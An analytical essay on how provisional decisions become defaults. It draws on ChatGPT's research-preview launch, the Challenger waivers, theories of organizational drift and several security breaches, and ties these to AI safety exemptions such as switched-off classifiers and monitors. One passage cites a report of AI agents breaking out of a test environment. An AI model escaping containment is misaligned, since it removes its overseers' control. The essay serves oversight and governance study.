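# How temporary exemptions and research previews become permanent in AI deployment

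## What counts as a temporary decision, and when it has become the default

AI companies describe many of their decisions as temporary. A company may keep a new model for its own staff, release a product as an early experiment, turn off a filter during a test, or let a software agent act without asking first. Companies later confirm or withdraw some of these decisions, but others stay in force because nobody revisits them. A decision is provisional if its makers present it as temporary or conditional when they make it. A default is the arrangement that applies when nobody makes a new choice. The practical problem is telling when a provisional decision has become a default, and whether anyone chose to make it one.

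ChatGPT is the best-known case. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, and its staff called the launch a "low-key research preview". A research preview is a release that its maker labels early and experimental, usually with limits on users, support or recommended use. According to a passage from The Atlantic that the software developer Willison (2023) quotes on his blog, many employees outside the project, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch. Others ran a betting pool on how many people would use the tool in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) instead describes a poll on the company's Slack in which most guesses fell between 10,000 and 50,000 and colleagues dismissed a suggestion of a million. ChatGPT passed a million users in five days. In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026)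 referred to "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which is 12,000 times the highest bet in the pool, though that count may include products other than ChatGPT.

### Promotion and drift

It is fine for a preview to become a product. Companies run previews to find out whether something is worth keeping, and a successful preview normally ends in general availability, when the company offers the product to all eligible customers as finished. But the conditions the company attached at the start deserve attention, because people can meet them, replace them, or forget them.

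A provisional arrangement can become permanent through promotion, which is a recorded decision based on evidence, or through drift, which happens without such a decision. The two can look identical from outside because both may end with the same product and the same users. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to go back to the original conditions and trace what happened to each one.

OpenAI attached several conditions to ChatGPT, with different outcomes. The simplest condition was the price. In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) said it wanted users' feedback and made the service free "during the research preview". Two months later, it publicly replaced that condition. In *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (2023), OpenAI announced a plan at $20 a month and promised to keep a free version.

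Two other conditions concerned how people should use the system. *Appendix 2 – ChatGPT Disclaimers*, a supplement to an academic paper, contains screenshots of ChatGPT's early welcome screens. On one, OpenAI described the system as "not intended to give advice". On another, it warned that its trainers might review conversations and asked users not to share sensitive information in them. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), users can now get personalized explanations of their health records, and users in the United States can connect their financial accounts and, on some plans, their credit reports. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its May 2026 note on the finance feature that ChatGPT can help people understand and plan, but not act as a financial, legal, tax or investment adviser. The company has therefore narrowed the condition on advice and, for these features, reversed the one on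 sensitive information by inviting the kind of records it once asked users not to share.

OpenAI announced the features and dated the announcements, so this is not forgetting. It is not clearly promotion either, because the release notes describe the features without giving the evidence that the system was ready to handle a stranger's bank statements. An outsider cannot tell from the notes whether OpenAI has a document that sets out that evidence.

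The launch post also contained a condition too vague for anyone to meet or break, which makes it easy to forget. OpenAI expected its content filter to miss some unsafe material and to block some harmless material "for now", but it gave no acceptable error rate and no date for measuring the filter's errors.

### Four kinds of provisional decision

Some provisional decisions limit who may use a model. The tightest limit is internal deployment, the use of a model for real work inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. Looser limits admit selected customers or regions, and OpenAI's release notes for autumn 2026 include an example of each. University laboratories on a life-sciences plan get the model GPT-Rosalind only after "trusted-access approval". A new line of always-on agents called dots went to eligible Pro subscribers, but not to those in the European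 Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom "at launch". Limits of this kind don't change the model itself. They tend to loosen one group at a time, and each new group looks small beside the number of people who already have access.

A label such as "research preview" or "beta" works differently. It lowers what users should expect from the software, but need not change the software or limit who can use it. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of product for ChatGPT, told The Verge in 2024 that early adopters knew they had to double-check the answers. He said most people are not engineers and should be able to rely on ChatGPT like any other tool, but "we're not there yet". A warning can therefore remain accurate after the people who understood it have become a small minority of users.

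Another kind of temporary decision is to switch off a safeguard. A safeguard is any measure that limits what a model can do or what people can use it for, such as a filter, a monitor or an access limit. One common type is the classifier, a separate model that judges requests or actions and can block them. Researchers who want to measure what a model is capable of may need the classifier switched off. To do that they need an exemption (also called a waiver or an exception), which is permission to depart from a safety or security rule that would otherwise apply. While the safeguard is off, they rely on a compensating control, which is a substitute protection such as a test machine with no internet connection. If an engineer reconnects the machine for an unrelated reason, the exemption stays in force without the protection that justified it.

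The remaining kind is a permission that someone grants to an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself. The owner of a dot gives it a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines "what it can do on its own". Programmers make a similar choice when they turn on auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so that it can proceed without a person approving each step. No committee reviews most of these grants. An ordinary user makes them in a settings menu, often while doing something else, and may never open that menu again.

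A single release can involve several of these decisions. When OpenAI released dots, it limited the regions where it was available, labeled it "beta" for Enterprise customers, and gave users a set of permissions to grant. Anyone keeping a record needs a separate entry for each decision, because OpenAI could drop the "beta" label and keep the regional limit.

### A test for when the temporary has become the default

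A temporary decision has become the default when its original reason no longer applies or was never checked, other work depends on it, and anyone who wants to end it has to justify doing so. This is a better test than age, because a two-year-old exemption may have an owner who checks it every month, while a two-week-old one may already be impossible to remove.

To apply the part about reasons, a reviewer compares the reason written down at the time with the facts today. For example, if a team switched off a monitor because it was crashing a test, the reviewer checks whether the monitor still crashes the test. If nobody wrote a reason down, the reviewer should treat the reason as never checked, because one that colleagues reconstruct afterwards will usually fit whatever they are now doing.

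Dependence is easier to find. The reviewer asks what would stop working if somebody ended the arrangement tomorrow, and who would complain.

The burden of proof depends on what happens when people do nothing. An exemption with a scheduled review continues after the review date unless someone ends it, while an exemption with automatic expiry stops on its end date unless someone renews it. A label such as "beta" doesn't show what happens by default. In October 2026 OpenAI released a beta feature for its coding tool Codex that suggests the user's next message. The feature is on by default, so users who dislike it have to turn it off. Dots for Enterprise customers are also in beta but are off by default, so someone has to decide to turn them on.

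An arrangement that satisfies all three parts is a default, even if its owners call it temporary. Meeting only one part proves little. For example, a forgotten test account may no longer serve a purpose, but anyone can close it in a minute, and a finished product has customers who depend on it because the company wanted customers. The test also does not distinguish promotion from drift, so the reviewer still has to look for a recorded decision and the evidence behind it. If these are missing, the cause may be mundane, such as a change of staff, or it may be what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance, in which departures from a standard come to seem acceptable because nothing has yet gone wrong.

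### ChatGPT under the test

OpenAI said publicly that the preview was meant to learn from users, and it did. The Verge reports that within weeks the team was shipping updates in response to complaints, such as those about long-winded answers. The post introducing the paid plan has a section headed "Learning from the research preview", which mentions feedback from millions of people and lists drafting, brainstorming, programming and studying as uses they found valuable. It does not discuss the weaknesses listed in the launch post, such as plausible but false answers and occasional compliance with harmful requests, or report whether they had lessened. The Atlantic's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* reports a less public reason for the launch: chief executive Sam Altman wanted partly to get ahead of competitors, and pushed for it despite staff worries about whether the tool was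 ready. Competitors soon had their own chatbots, so that reason no longer applies either. OpenAI seems to have checked whether people wanted ChatGPT, but the two posts do not show whether it checked the listed dangers before making the service permanent.

People and businesses clearly depend on OpenAI's service. In 2026 the company reported more than 50 million subscribers and drew over 40% of its revenue from business customers, and CTV News cited its figure of more than two million businesses using its models. People also depend on particular models. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users missed the older GPT-4o that the company quickly restored it. The backlash changed how OpenAI plans to shut models down, according to the introduction to *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*, an interview with Turley.

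Turley has given two accounts of how the preview was supposed to end, and they place the burden of proof differently. In 2024 he recalled thinking that the team would release ChatGPT and then "come back after the holiday to look at the learnings". In March 2026, in the BG2Pod podcast interview *ChatGPT* (2026), he described it as a demo and said "we were going to wind it down after a month". The first account describes a loose scheduled review, under which ChatGPT stays up unless the team decides otherwise. The second is much closer to automatic expiry. Both are recollections from years later, and the launch post gives no end date, so the public record cannot settle which plan was real or whether the team held both at once.

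Turley told BG2Pod that the demo went viral and the staff concluded that they had a product. A product cannot go offline every time it runs out of capacity, so they added subscriptions to manage demand. By then it was more or less settled that ChatGPT would stay open, because anyone who wanted to close it would have had to argue against millions of users. The GPT-4o episode suggests that by 2025 even retiring one model had to be defended.

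ChatGPT meets all three criteria for a default. The February 2023 announcement is the closest OpenAI came to publicly promoting it from preview to default, since it was dated, stated a decision and cited evidence. But the evidence was about usefulness. OpenAI also called the new plan a "pilot", which made it another provisional decision, and the announcement did not say the preview was over. This looks like promotion as a business decision. The case for drift is stronger on accuracy and safety, though internal reviews that OpenAI never published could overturn it.

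### Restrictions persist too

A restriction can outlast its reason, just as a relaxation can. When ChatGPT came out, DeepMind had decided for security reasons not to release its chatbot Sparrow, and Google was offering LaMDA only in a test environment, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. OpenAI had nearly held ChatGPT back too, for reasons that had little to do with safety. According to a Forbes report that Willison (2025) quotes, the company shelved its chatbot in the autumn of 2022 to work on more specialized tools, then reversed that decision in November after those tools failed to catch on with its own staff. If they had caught on, the chatbot might have stayed unreleased without anyone judging it dangerous.

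Turley's BG2Pod interview contains two smaller examples. OpenAI kept GPT-4 behind a paywall because it lacked the capacity to serve everyone. When a later version proved far cheaper to run, OpenAI made that version free, so the restriction ended once the reason for it was gone. The requirement to log in to ChatGPT lasted longer, even though Altman, by Turley's account, had objected to it from about the first day. Turley counts the removal of the requirement among the biggest single boosts to the product's growth.

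Persistence alone is not evidence that a decision was unsafe, so a reviewer still has to find out what the decision allows or prevents and what it was for. OpenAI excluded European Pro subscribers from dots "at launch" and gave no end date. If the exclusion is still in force in two years, OpenAI may have found a real problem, a regulator may have objected, or nobody may have got round to lifting it.

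## Why temporary decisions persist

Some temporary arrangements last because people forget about them, but others are reviewed repeatedly and kept each time. Sociologists and engineers have studied the second kind mainly by analyzing accidents, while economists have found a milder form in everyday choices such as health insurance. Much of the accident research goes back to the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew. NASA managers had known for years about the fault that caused the accident and had repeatedly signed papers allowing the shuttle to fly with it.

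### The Challenger waivers

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the two solid-fuel boosters that helped lift the space shuttle. It built them in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup to the first. *An Accident Rooted in History* (1986), a chapter of the report by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, traces the joint problem to a 1977 pressure test in which the joints opened slightly under load instead of closing. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings, but on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, it burned 0.053 inches into one of them.

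NASA's rules required a system like the booster joint to survive a failure and still end the mission safely. In December 1982, managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster program, accepted that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened, so the joint no longer met the rule. Headquarters waived the rule for the joint in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Two officials told the Commission that NASA approved the waiver so the flight could go ahead, but the man who signed it denied any connection. Long afterwards, some documents at Marshall and Thiokol still classed the joint as having a working backup.

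When more damage appeared in 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. Based on that margin of about 5%, Marshall recorded the problem as no obstacle to future launches. In June 1985, inspectors took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight. The first ring had lost 0.171 inches and had never sealed, and gas had begun to erode the second.

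Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded by imposing a launch constraint in July 1985. Marshall's definition kept a constraint in place until staff had fixed the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy described a weaker requirement to the Commission: managers had to present the latest data and show that the damage was within their experience. He waived the constraint for all six flights that followed between 29 July 1985 and 12 January 1986. Inspectors found heat damage on nozzle seals from five of them.

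Each waiver covered a single flight, so the exemption expired automatically and someone had to decide again every few weeks. But Mulloy compared each new flight with earlier damage, so the damage that had alarmed him in June became part of what he judged the August damage against. A commissioner asked him whether the criteria for flying had risen as the observed erosion rose, and he agreed that they had.

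His superiors could not correct him because, according to *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, another chapter of the report, the senior officials responsible for the launch did not know about the constraint or the six waivers. In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months. A Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, wrote the request to close this one while his colleagues were still looking for a fix. When the Commission asked him why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request, but the staff who ran the tracking system entered the problem as closed anyway. The Commission's hearing transcript mentions a closure entry for the constraint dated 18 December, four weeks before Challenger's readiness review. Because the problem was recorded as closed, no waiver appeared necessary, and Challenger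 flew without one on record.

The constraint arose from a nozzle joint. The joint that failed on Challenger was between two booster segments, and Marshall had recorded no constraint for that kind. Enforcing the nozzle constraint would still have grounded the shuttle. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, pressed Mulloy, suggesting that if the erosion analysis had failed for one joint, he should have doubted it for the other.

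Diane Vaughan, who coined the term normalization of deviance, began her study of Challenger looking for misconduct, which she defined as involving broken rules. She picked the three most controversial apparent violations and found "actions completely in accordance with NASA rules", as quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. The Commission had misread the waiver process, among other things. An auditor who checked only for missing signatures and skipped steps would have found little wrong with the early waivers, because the change was in how much damage managers considered normal.

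### What 24 safe flights could show

According to the physicist Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), an appendix to the Commission's report, the approvals rested on the argument that NASA had flown with the same risk before without failure, so it could accept the risk again. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little evidence that the next will be safe.

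The record did say something, and it is possible to work out how much. Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster. Let p be the chance of disaster on any one flight, and assume that it is the same each time and that flights don't affect one another. The chance of 24 safe flights is then (1 − p)^24. A standard way to set an upper limit on p is to find the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

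(1 − p)^24 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

The 95% upper bound is about 11.7%, or roughly one flight in nine. This is the highest rate that the clean record alone leaves reasonably plausible, not an estimate of the true rate, which could be far lower. NASA management quoted 1 in 100,000. To bring the upper bound down that far by flying, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss.

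Feynman reported that a reasonable failure rate for mature solid rockets was about 1 in 50, which comes to about 1 in 25 for a shuttle with two of them. At that rate, a shuttle would still have about a 38% chance of completing 24 flights safely.

The bound depends heavily on the assumption that p stays the same, which was false. Thiokol switched to a different putty in the joints in 1983. Marshall raised the leak-check pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch, which blew holes in the putty and let gas reach the rings more often. The share of flights with nozzle seal damage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. The joint temperature at Challenger's launch was 31°F, while the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F. Counting only the flights that resembled Challenger's in one of these respects gives much weaker bounds.

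| Earlier flights counted | Number without disaster | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24 | 11.7% |
| Both kinds of joint leak-checked at 200 psi | 8 | 31.2% |
| Joint temperature of 63°F or below | 4 | 52.7% |
| Joint temperature near 31°F | 0 | No bound |

The lower rows are too pessimistic if read alone, because engineers can learn something about a cold flight from a warm one. How much they can learn depends on whether they understand what caused the damage, and nobody fully understood that in 1986.

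AI companies change what they are testing far more than NASA did. If a team has run 24 trials with a monitor switched off and without a problem, 16 of them may have used an earlier version of the model. If the two versions behave alike, all 24 trials count and the bound on the failure rate is 11.7%. If they don't, only eight count and the bound is 31.2%. When the next version arrives, the count may return to zero. If the team justified the exemption by saying that the model could not do something dangerous, that justification may also no longer hold for a more capable version. However, AI teams can run trials more easily than NASA could. Three thousand trials without a problem would lower the bound to 0.1%, provided that they used the current model and were not near-copies of the same situation.

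Counting only disasters also leaves out the most useful evidence. The night before the Challenger launch, managers looked at the temperatures of flights that had suffered seal damage and saw no pattern. The Commission later included the undamaged flights and found three incidents of damage in the 20 flights at 66°F or above, but damage on all four flights at 63°F or below.

### Drift without a meeting

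Many arrangements become permanent without anyone having to sign something, as Mulloy did. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) offered a general account of how this happens. He pictured people in an organization as working within three boundaries, beyond which the business fails financially, the workload becomes unbearable, or the work stops being safe. Managers push activity away from financial failure, and workers look for ways to reduce their workload. Both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary. People constantly try small variations in how they do a job, and under these pressures the variations that save money or effort tend to persist.

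Backup protections can hide this movement, because removing one of several safeguards against the same danger has no visible effect. Rasmussen used the Zeebrugge ferry disaster as an example. People responsible for ship design, harbour design, cargo, passengers and schedules had each made sensible savings, and none could see what the others' savings had done to the ship's safety. The same could happen in an AI company if one team turned off a monitor because a filter was still running, while another loosened the filter because it believed the monitor was on.

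Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would help much, since people adapt and use them up. He also thought safety campaigns work only as long as someone keeps up the pressure. He preferred to make the limit of safe operation visible and let people practise working near it. A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduces the drift he described. This supports the logic of his account, but a model built from his assumptions cannot show how often real organizations behave this way.

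Temporary decisions can persist without commercial pressure. In April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Almost two years of investigation found no single culprit. In *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook attributed the accident partly to what he called practical drift, the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Each unit adapts the rules to its own work, often for good reasons, until the written procedure describes something that nobody does. To detect this drift, a reviewer would have to go beyond reading the records and watch people work or, for an AI agent, compare the permissions on file with the actions in its logs.

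Sidney Dekker's idea of drift into failure, as summarized in the Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift*, is mainly that small choices, each reasonable to the people making it, add up until the whole system is in danger. If he is right, a reviewer who compares this month's arrangement with last month's instead of the original conditions will approve every step.

### Doing nothing, and the price of going back

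These accounts concern dangerous work, but people also keep existing arrangements when very little is at stake. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students imaginary decisions, such as how to invest an inheritance. Some students saw the options presented neutrally, while others saw one described as the existing arrangement, which made it more popular. Extrapolating from the results, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that if two options were equally popular when presented neutrally, making one the status quo would raise its share from 50% to 59%. With four equally popular options, its share would rise from 25% to 38.5%.

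"Status Quo Bias in Decision Making" reports a similar pattern in real choices at Harvard University, where employees could change health plans every year. Among employees aged 21 to 31, only 6.4% of recent joiners picked the university's long-established plan, compared with 27.4% of those who had enrolled before 1980. Among those aged 52 to 61, the figures were 24.7% and 50%. Newer plans had become available, but few long-standing members switched, and many of those who did chose a cheaper version of the same plan. A committee reviewing an exemption may behave similarly, preferring a small amendment to a fresh decision.

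Their study of retirement savings is weaker evidence of bias. Only 28% of the participants surveyed had ever changed how they divided their contributions between two funds, although changing was free. But new and long-standing members mostly divided their money in similar ways, so many of those who never changed may already have had the division they wanted.

The students in the experiments were always shown an alternative. Samuelson and Zeckhauser pointed out that people in ordinary life often aren't, and that "the first decision is to recognize that there is a decision". In organizations, a manager who reverses an earlier choice may also seem to be admitting that it was wrong. Mulloy was in a related position because he both imposed the launch constraint and judged whether to waive it.

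Sometimes keeping the existing arrangement is rational. Reversing it takes money and time, and takes more of both as other people build on it. By August 1985 Thiokol had listed 43 possible redesigns for the joints between the shuttle's booster segments, but one of its supervisors warned that some of the better long-term solutions would take several years. Grounding the shuttle for that long would have disrupted everyone who was counting on a launch. OpenAI faced a small version of this problem when it withdrew GPT-4o and had to bring it back.

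A reviewer should count the future cost of stopping, but not what the organization has already spent, which is gone either way. People find this hard. Samuelson and Zeckhauser cite the inquiry into the collapse of the Teton Dam in Idaho, which found that the responsible agency had never stopped construction of a dam once it had started, even when builders found safety flaws.

A decision is therefore easiest to reverse at the beginning, when people know least about its effects. David Collingridge described this dilemma for new technologies in 1980, and Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies now face it.

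### How far the account fits AI companies

Barkett and colleagues compare AI developers with the organizations behind the Challenger disaster, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They find four mechanisms in the older cases and argue that all of them now operate together in AI companies. Some of these mechanisms have much stronger support than others.

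The first is production pressure, which moves the burden of proof onto whoever wants to slow down. AI companies do compete, but the claim that the burden of proof has shifted as it did at NASA rests on a 2014 book, a 2016 theoretical model of an AI race, a 2018 paper about race rhetoric and a 2025 paper on cooperation between laboratories. The first three predate ChatGPT. Together, these sources don't provide a record of launch decisions like the one the Commission assembled, so for now the claim is an analogy.

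To argue that past success creates false assurance, Barkett and colleagues do cite evidence from an AI laboratory, OpenAI's August 2026 report on agents that broke out of a test environment in July. The report documents a containment failure, but it would support their argument only if it also showed that earlier uneventful tests had made staff less careful, and they do not cite it for that. Their claim that each release without a catastrophe makes stricter standards harder to argue for is again an inference from the older cases.

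Structural secrecy is Vaughan's term for how hierarchy and divided work keep warnings from reaching the people who decide. The evidence cited for it in AI is the public departures of safety researchers, several of whom said that their companies put products first. Their testimony deserves weight, but it better fits a case in which leaders heard the warnings and overruled them. Jan Leike, one of those cited, was an executive at OpenAI as well as its head of alignment, and someone that senior who resigns over priorities has probably made the case to other leaders and lost. The NASA officials who approved the launch, by contrast, had never heard of the constraint.

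The claim that oversight is weak is the best supported, because anyone can check it against the companies' published safety frameworks, under which the companies define the tests, run them and enforce the results themselves. Barkett and colleagues compare this to Boeing, whose employees did much of the safety certification work on the 737 MAX on behalf of the American aviation regulator. They call the mechanism "erosion", which implies that oversight was once stronger, but they also describe AI governance as embryonic. The frameworks show that outside control is weak, which is a serious finding, but they don't show that it has declined.

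Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof", and that the departures and revised safety policies could equally come from organizations learning under difficult conditions. They also accept that AI developers discuss their own risks far more than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage.

### Telling learning from drift

The accident studies cannot show how often drift does harm, because researchers chose Challenger, Zeebrugge and the Black Hawks for having ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in every industry it covered, from oil and gas to healthcare. But the review looked at research applying the concept, where one would expect to find it. To estimate how often drift does harm, researchers would have to start with all exemptions, such as the backlog of waivers NASA had built up by the time it lost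 the shuttle Columbia in 2003, and count how many led to harm. Nobody seems to have done this for AI companies, and outsiders could not do it without access to the companies' records.

Hindsight distorts the cases too. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, wrote in July 1985 that a seal failure could bring "a catastrophe of the highest order", and after the accident it is hard to see how anyone ignored him. Yet even Boisjoly testified, in *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, that he had been comfortable with continuing to fly under normal conditions, meaning those within past experience. Mulloy also had a specific explanation for the June damage, which was that the old leak check had been too gentle to reveal a badly seated ring. NASA adopted the stronger check for later flights, and at the time this would have looked a lot like learning from the damage.

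NASA was partly learning from experience. Feynman counted 16 serious failures in about 250,000 seconds of running the shuttle's main engines. Thirteen came in the first half of that time and three in the second, as engineers found faults and fixed them. Relaxing a restriction after such a record can be sensible, and Rasmussen argued that working close to a well-understood limit may be safer than demanding a large margin that people will quietly erode.

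The same engines are also a clear example of drift. Under the original rule, engineers could certify an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had run for twice as long without failing. When turbine blades began to crack, NASA gave up this factor of two and set the limit for some blades at 1,375 seconds, a running time at which it had already found a crack. Officials then argued that a crack did not count as a failure unless the blade broke completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman conceded that the argument might be right, but nobody had shown that cracks always grew slowly enough to keep a blade from breaking in flight.

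In the first case the engines improved, and in the second the definition of failure changed. If a company relaxes a safeguard, either the system or the company's knowledge of it should have changed, and somebody should be able to name the test, repair or measurement responsible. This is probably the most useful thing for a reviewer to check. A lack of problems so far is a weak justification unless the current system has been through a great many trials under current conditions.

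Barkett and colleagues propose a test in which outsiders would collect successive versions of companies' safety policies and check whether the changes follow new safety findings, which would suggest learning, or competitive events, which would suggest drift. The test is worth trying, but the timing will often be ambiguous. AI companies release models so often that almost any revision will fall close to a rival's launch, and a new model can bring new safety findings and new competition in the same week. Even the people involved in the March 1983 waiver could not agree on whether the coming launch had prompted it.

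A limit set in advance is harder to argue with. Thiokol had set a limit of 0.090 inches, and the damage found in the June 1985 inspection clearly exceeded it. NASA could have concluded that it did not understand the joint and stopped flying until it did. But the July briefing to headquarters left out how far the damage had exceeded the prediction, and the shuttle flew again that month.

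## Granting an exemption: what to write down, and what security incidents show

Thiokol wrote down its erosion limit in advance, and whoever grants an exemption can also write down the other facts a later reviewer will need. A usable record includes the rule the exemption departs from, the reason, the scope, the owner, the compensating control, the evidence that would end the exemption, the end date, and what happens on that date.

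Four well-documented security failures show why each of the eight entries is worth writing down. Judging by the published accounts, each entry was missing in at least one of the four cases. The cases concern passwords, encryption and customer data. In each, people relaxed a protection, or left one off, and then turned to other work. An AI company that switches off a filter for a test faces the same problem.

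### The rule and the scope

In late November 2023, hackers guessed the password to an old test account at Microsoft. The American and British governments attribute the group, which Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, to Russia's foreign intelligence service. According to Microsoft (2024), the hackers used the account's permissions to get into the email of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. The company noticed the attack on 12 January 2024, six or seven weeks after it began.

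The account did not have multi-factor authentication, a second login step (such as a code from a phone) that stops someone who has only guessed the password. Microsoft wrote in *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) that if the same team set up the account today, mandatory policy would ensure that it had this protection. Microsoft therefore had a rule by January 2024 that the account did not meet. Neither of the company's January posts gives the account's creation date or mentions an exemption. Perhaps nobody granted one, and the account simply predated the rule.

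A new safety rule creates an unwritten exemption for every existing system that breaks it. To avoid this, whoever introduces the rule has to list those systems and either fix each one or record a separate exemption for it. For example, if an AI company starts requiring a monitor on all its agents, someone needs to look for the agents that staff set up the month before.

Naming the rule also keeps an exemption from spreading to other rules. Under a policy the University of Texas at Austin revised in 2026, an owner with permission to expose a system to the public internet must still fix the system's vulnerabilities and get separate approval for any other exception.

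The scope of an exemption is who may use it, on which systems and for what work. In *Microsoft Executives Hacked*, the security expert Schneier (2024) asked how a test account involved in the breach could have had access to executives' email. According to Microsoft's guidance, the hackers used the account to take over an old test application, which had "elevated access to the Microsoft corporate environment", and used that to give themselves access to mailboxes. A scope entry that said only "test account" would have been accurate but would not have shown this access. The entry should list what the account can reach, and someone other than the owner should test whether it can reach anything else.

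In May, Microsoft (2024) reported that it had moved multi-factor authentication from "being required by policy to automatically enforced" across more than a million tenants, including those for tests and demonstrations. A tenant is a separate area of Microsoft's cloud with its own accounts. Automatic enforcement also helps with record-keeping, because people who could otherwise skip the rule without telling anyone have to ask for an exemption, and the request can become the first line of the record.

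### The compensating control and the end date

Microsoft had suffered another breach a few months earlier. In 2016 it had created a signing key, a secret code its systems used to approve the digital passes that let people into their email. Anyone with the key could make their own passes. Microsoft planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it still worked in May 2023, when a group called Storm-0558, which investigators link to China, began using it to read other people's email. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, counts 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals among the victims. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

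Companies regularly replace, or rotate, their signing keys so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. Microsoft had automated this for business customers, but staff still rotated the keys for personal accounts by hand, and not often. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process, Microsoft stopped rotating those keys. It intended to move them to the automated system but had not done so by the time of the intrusion.

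The pause was understandable at first, because another mistake during a rotation could have caused another outage, while the theft of a key was only a possibility. But rotation was the protection against theft, and Microsoft put nothing in its place. It did not even have an alert to tell the responsible teams that a key was getting old, which would have been a simple compensating control. The Board concluded that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept rotating keys by hand, finished the automatic system or set up such an alert. The conclusion about the alert is a little optimistic, since an alert works only if someone acts on it.

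Whoever assessed the pause could also have underestimated the danger. The key was supposed to work only for personal accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft's email service checked the passes let it open government accounts as well.

The Board gives no end date for the pause. The key's own end date was March 2021, but it stayed in use after that because rotation had stopped. An end date can protect an organization from a problem that nobody there has noticed. Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key when the Board finished its review, but if the key had stopped working in March 2021, it would have been useless in 2023 whenever they stole it.

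State Department staff, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. They noticed unusual activity in their email system on 15 June 2023, and the next day they saw several alerts from a rule they had written themselves. The rule relied on logs that Microsoft supplied only to customers on a premium plan. Microsoft later made security its top priority, and in its *September 2024 progress report* (2024) it announced that it now rotated these keys automatically in its public and US government clouds. The work was evidently feasible, but nobody had made it urgent before the breach.

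### The owner and the evidence that would end it

In the early 1990s, it was illegal to export most American products with strong encryption. Princeton CITP's *FREAK Attack* (2015) explains that the designers of SSL, the protocol that secured web connections, therefore included a deliberately weak "export mode", which either side of a connection could request. The export rules limited one common type of encryption key to 512 bits, according to DigiCert's *FREAK*.

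A slide presentation, *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*, dates the first version of SSL to 1995 and the loosening of the export rules to 2000. In March 2015, researchers announced FREAK, an attack that could force a connection into the weak mode even when both sides supported strong encryption. About 10% of popular websites were vulnerable. A related attack, Logjam, followed in May and affected 8%.

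This case fits the definition of an exemption less neatly, because the government demanded the weakness and no company had to ask for permission. Still, the export mode depended on a condition that anyone could check by looking up the export rules. But when the rules changed, nobody was responsible for removing the mode everywhere. Netscape had developed the protocol, SSL. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) recounts that a standards body carried the export mode into SSL's successor, TLS, in 1999. Thousands of website operators ran the servers. Netscape, the standards body and the operators could each reasonably have thought that removing the mode was someone else's job.

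Some operators may have had a good reason to keep the mode for a while after 2000, if they had customers with old browsers. But this would have been a new reason, and it needed its own end condition. An operator could have counted the visitors still using the weak mode and switched it off when the number got close to zero.

By 2015 many specialists assumed that almost no servers still offered export-grade encryption, and Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015) lists this among the reasons people had for not worrying. In fact, around one in ten popular sites still offered it. A good entry for the evidence that would end an exemption therefore includes something to measure, such as the share of visitors using the old mode, and the name of the person who will measure it.

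That person should normally be the owner. A team is a poor owner because each member can assume that another is monitoring the exemption. Owners can also change jobs. UT Austin requires an exception's owner to update or renew it when ownership changes, as well as before it expires. A company could go further and end any exemption whose owner has left, unless someone else agrees in writing to take it over.

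### The reason and what happens on the end date

Facebook used to let outside app developers collect data about a user's friends, including friends who had never installed the app. On 30 April 2014 it announced that it would stop, but it gave existing apps another year without telling users. It closed the old system on 30 April 2015. The US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) alleges that Facebook then privately allowed more than two dozen developers to continue, some for months and others for years. A few received the access "as a beta test", and Facebook left it active until June 2018.

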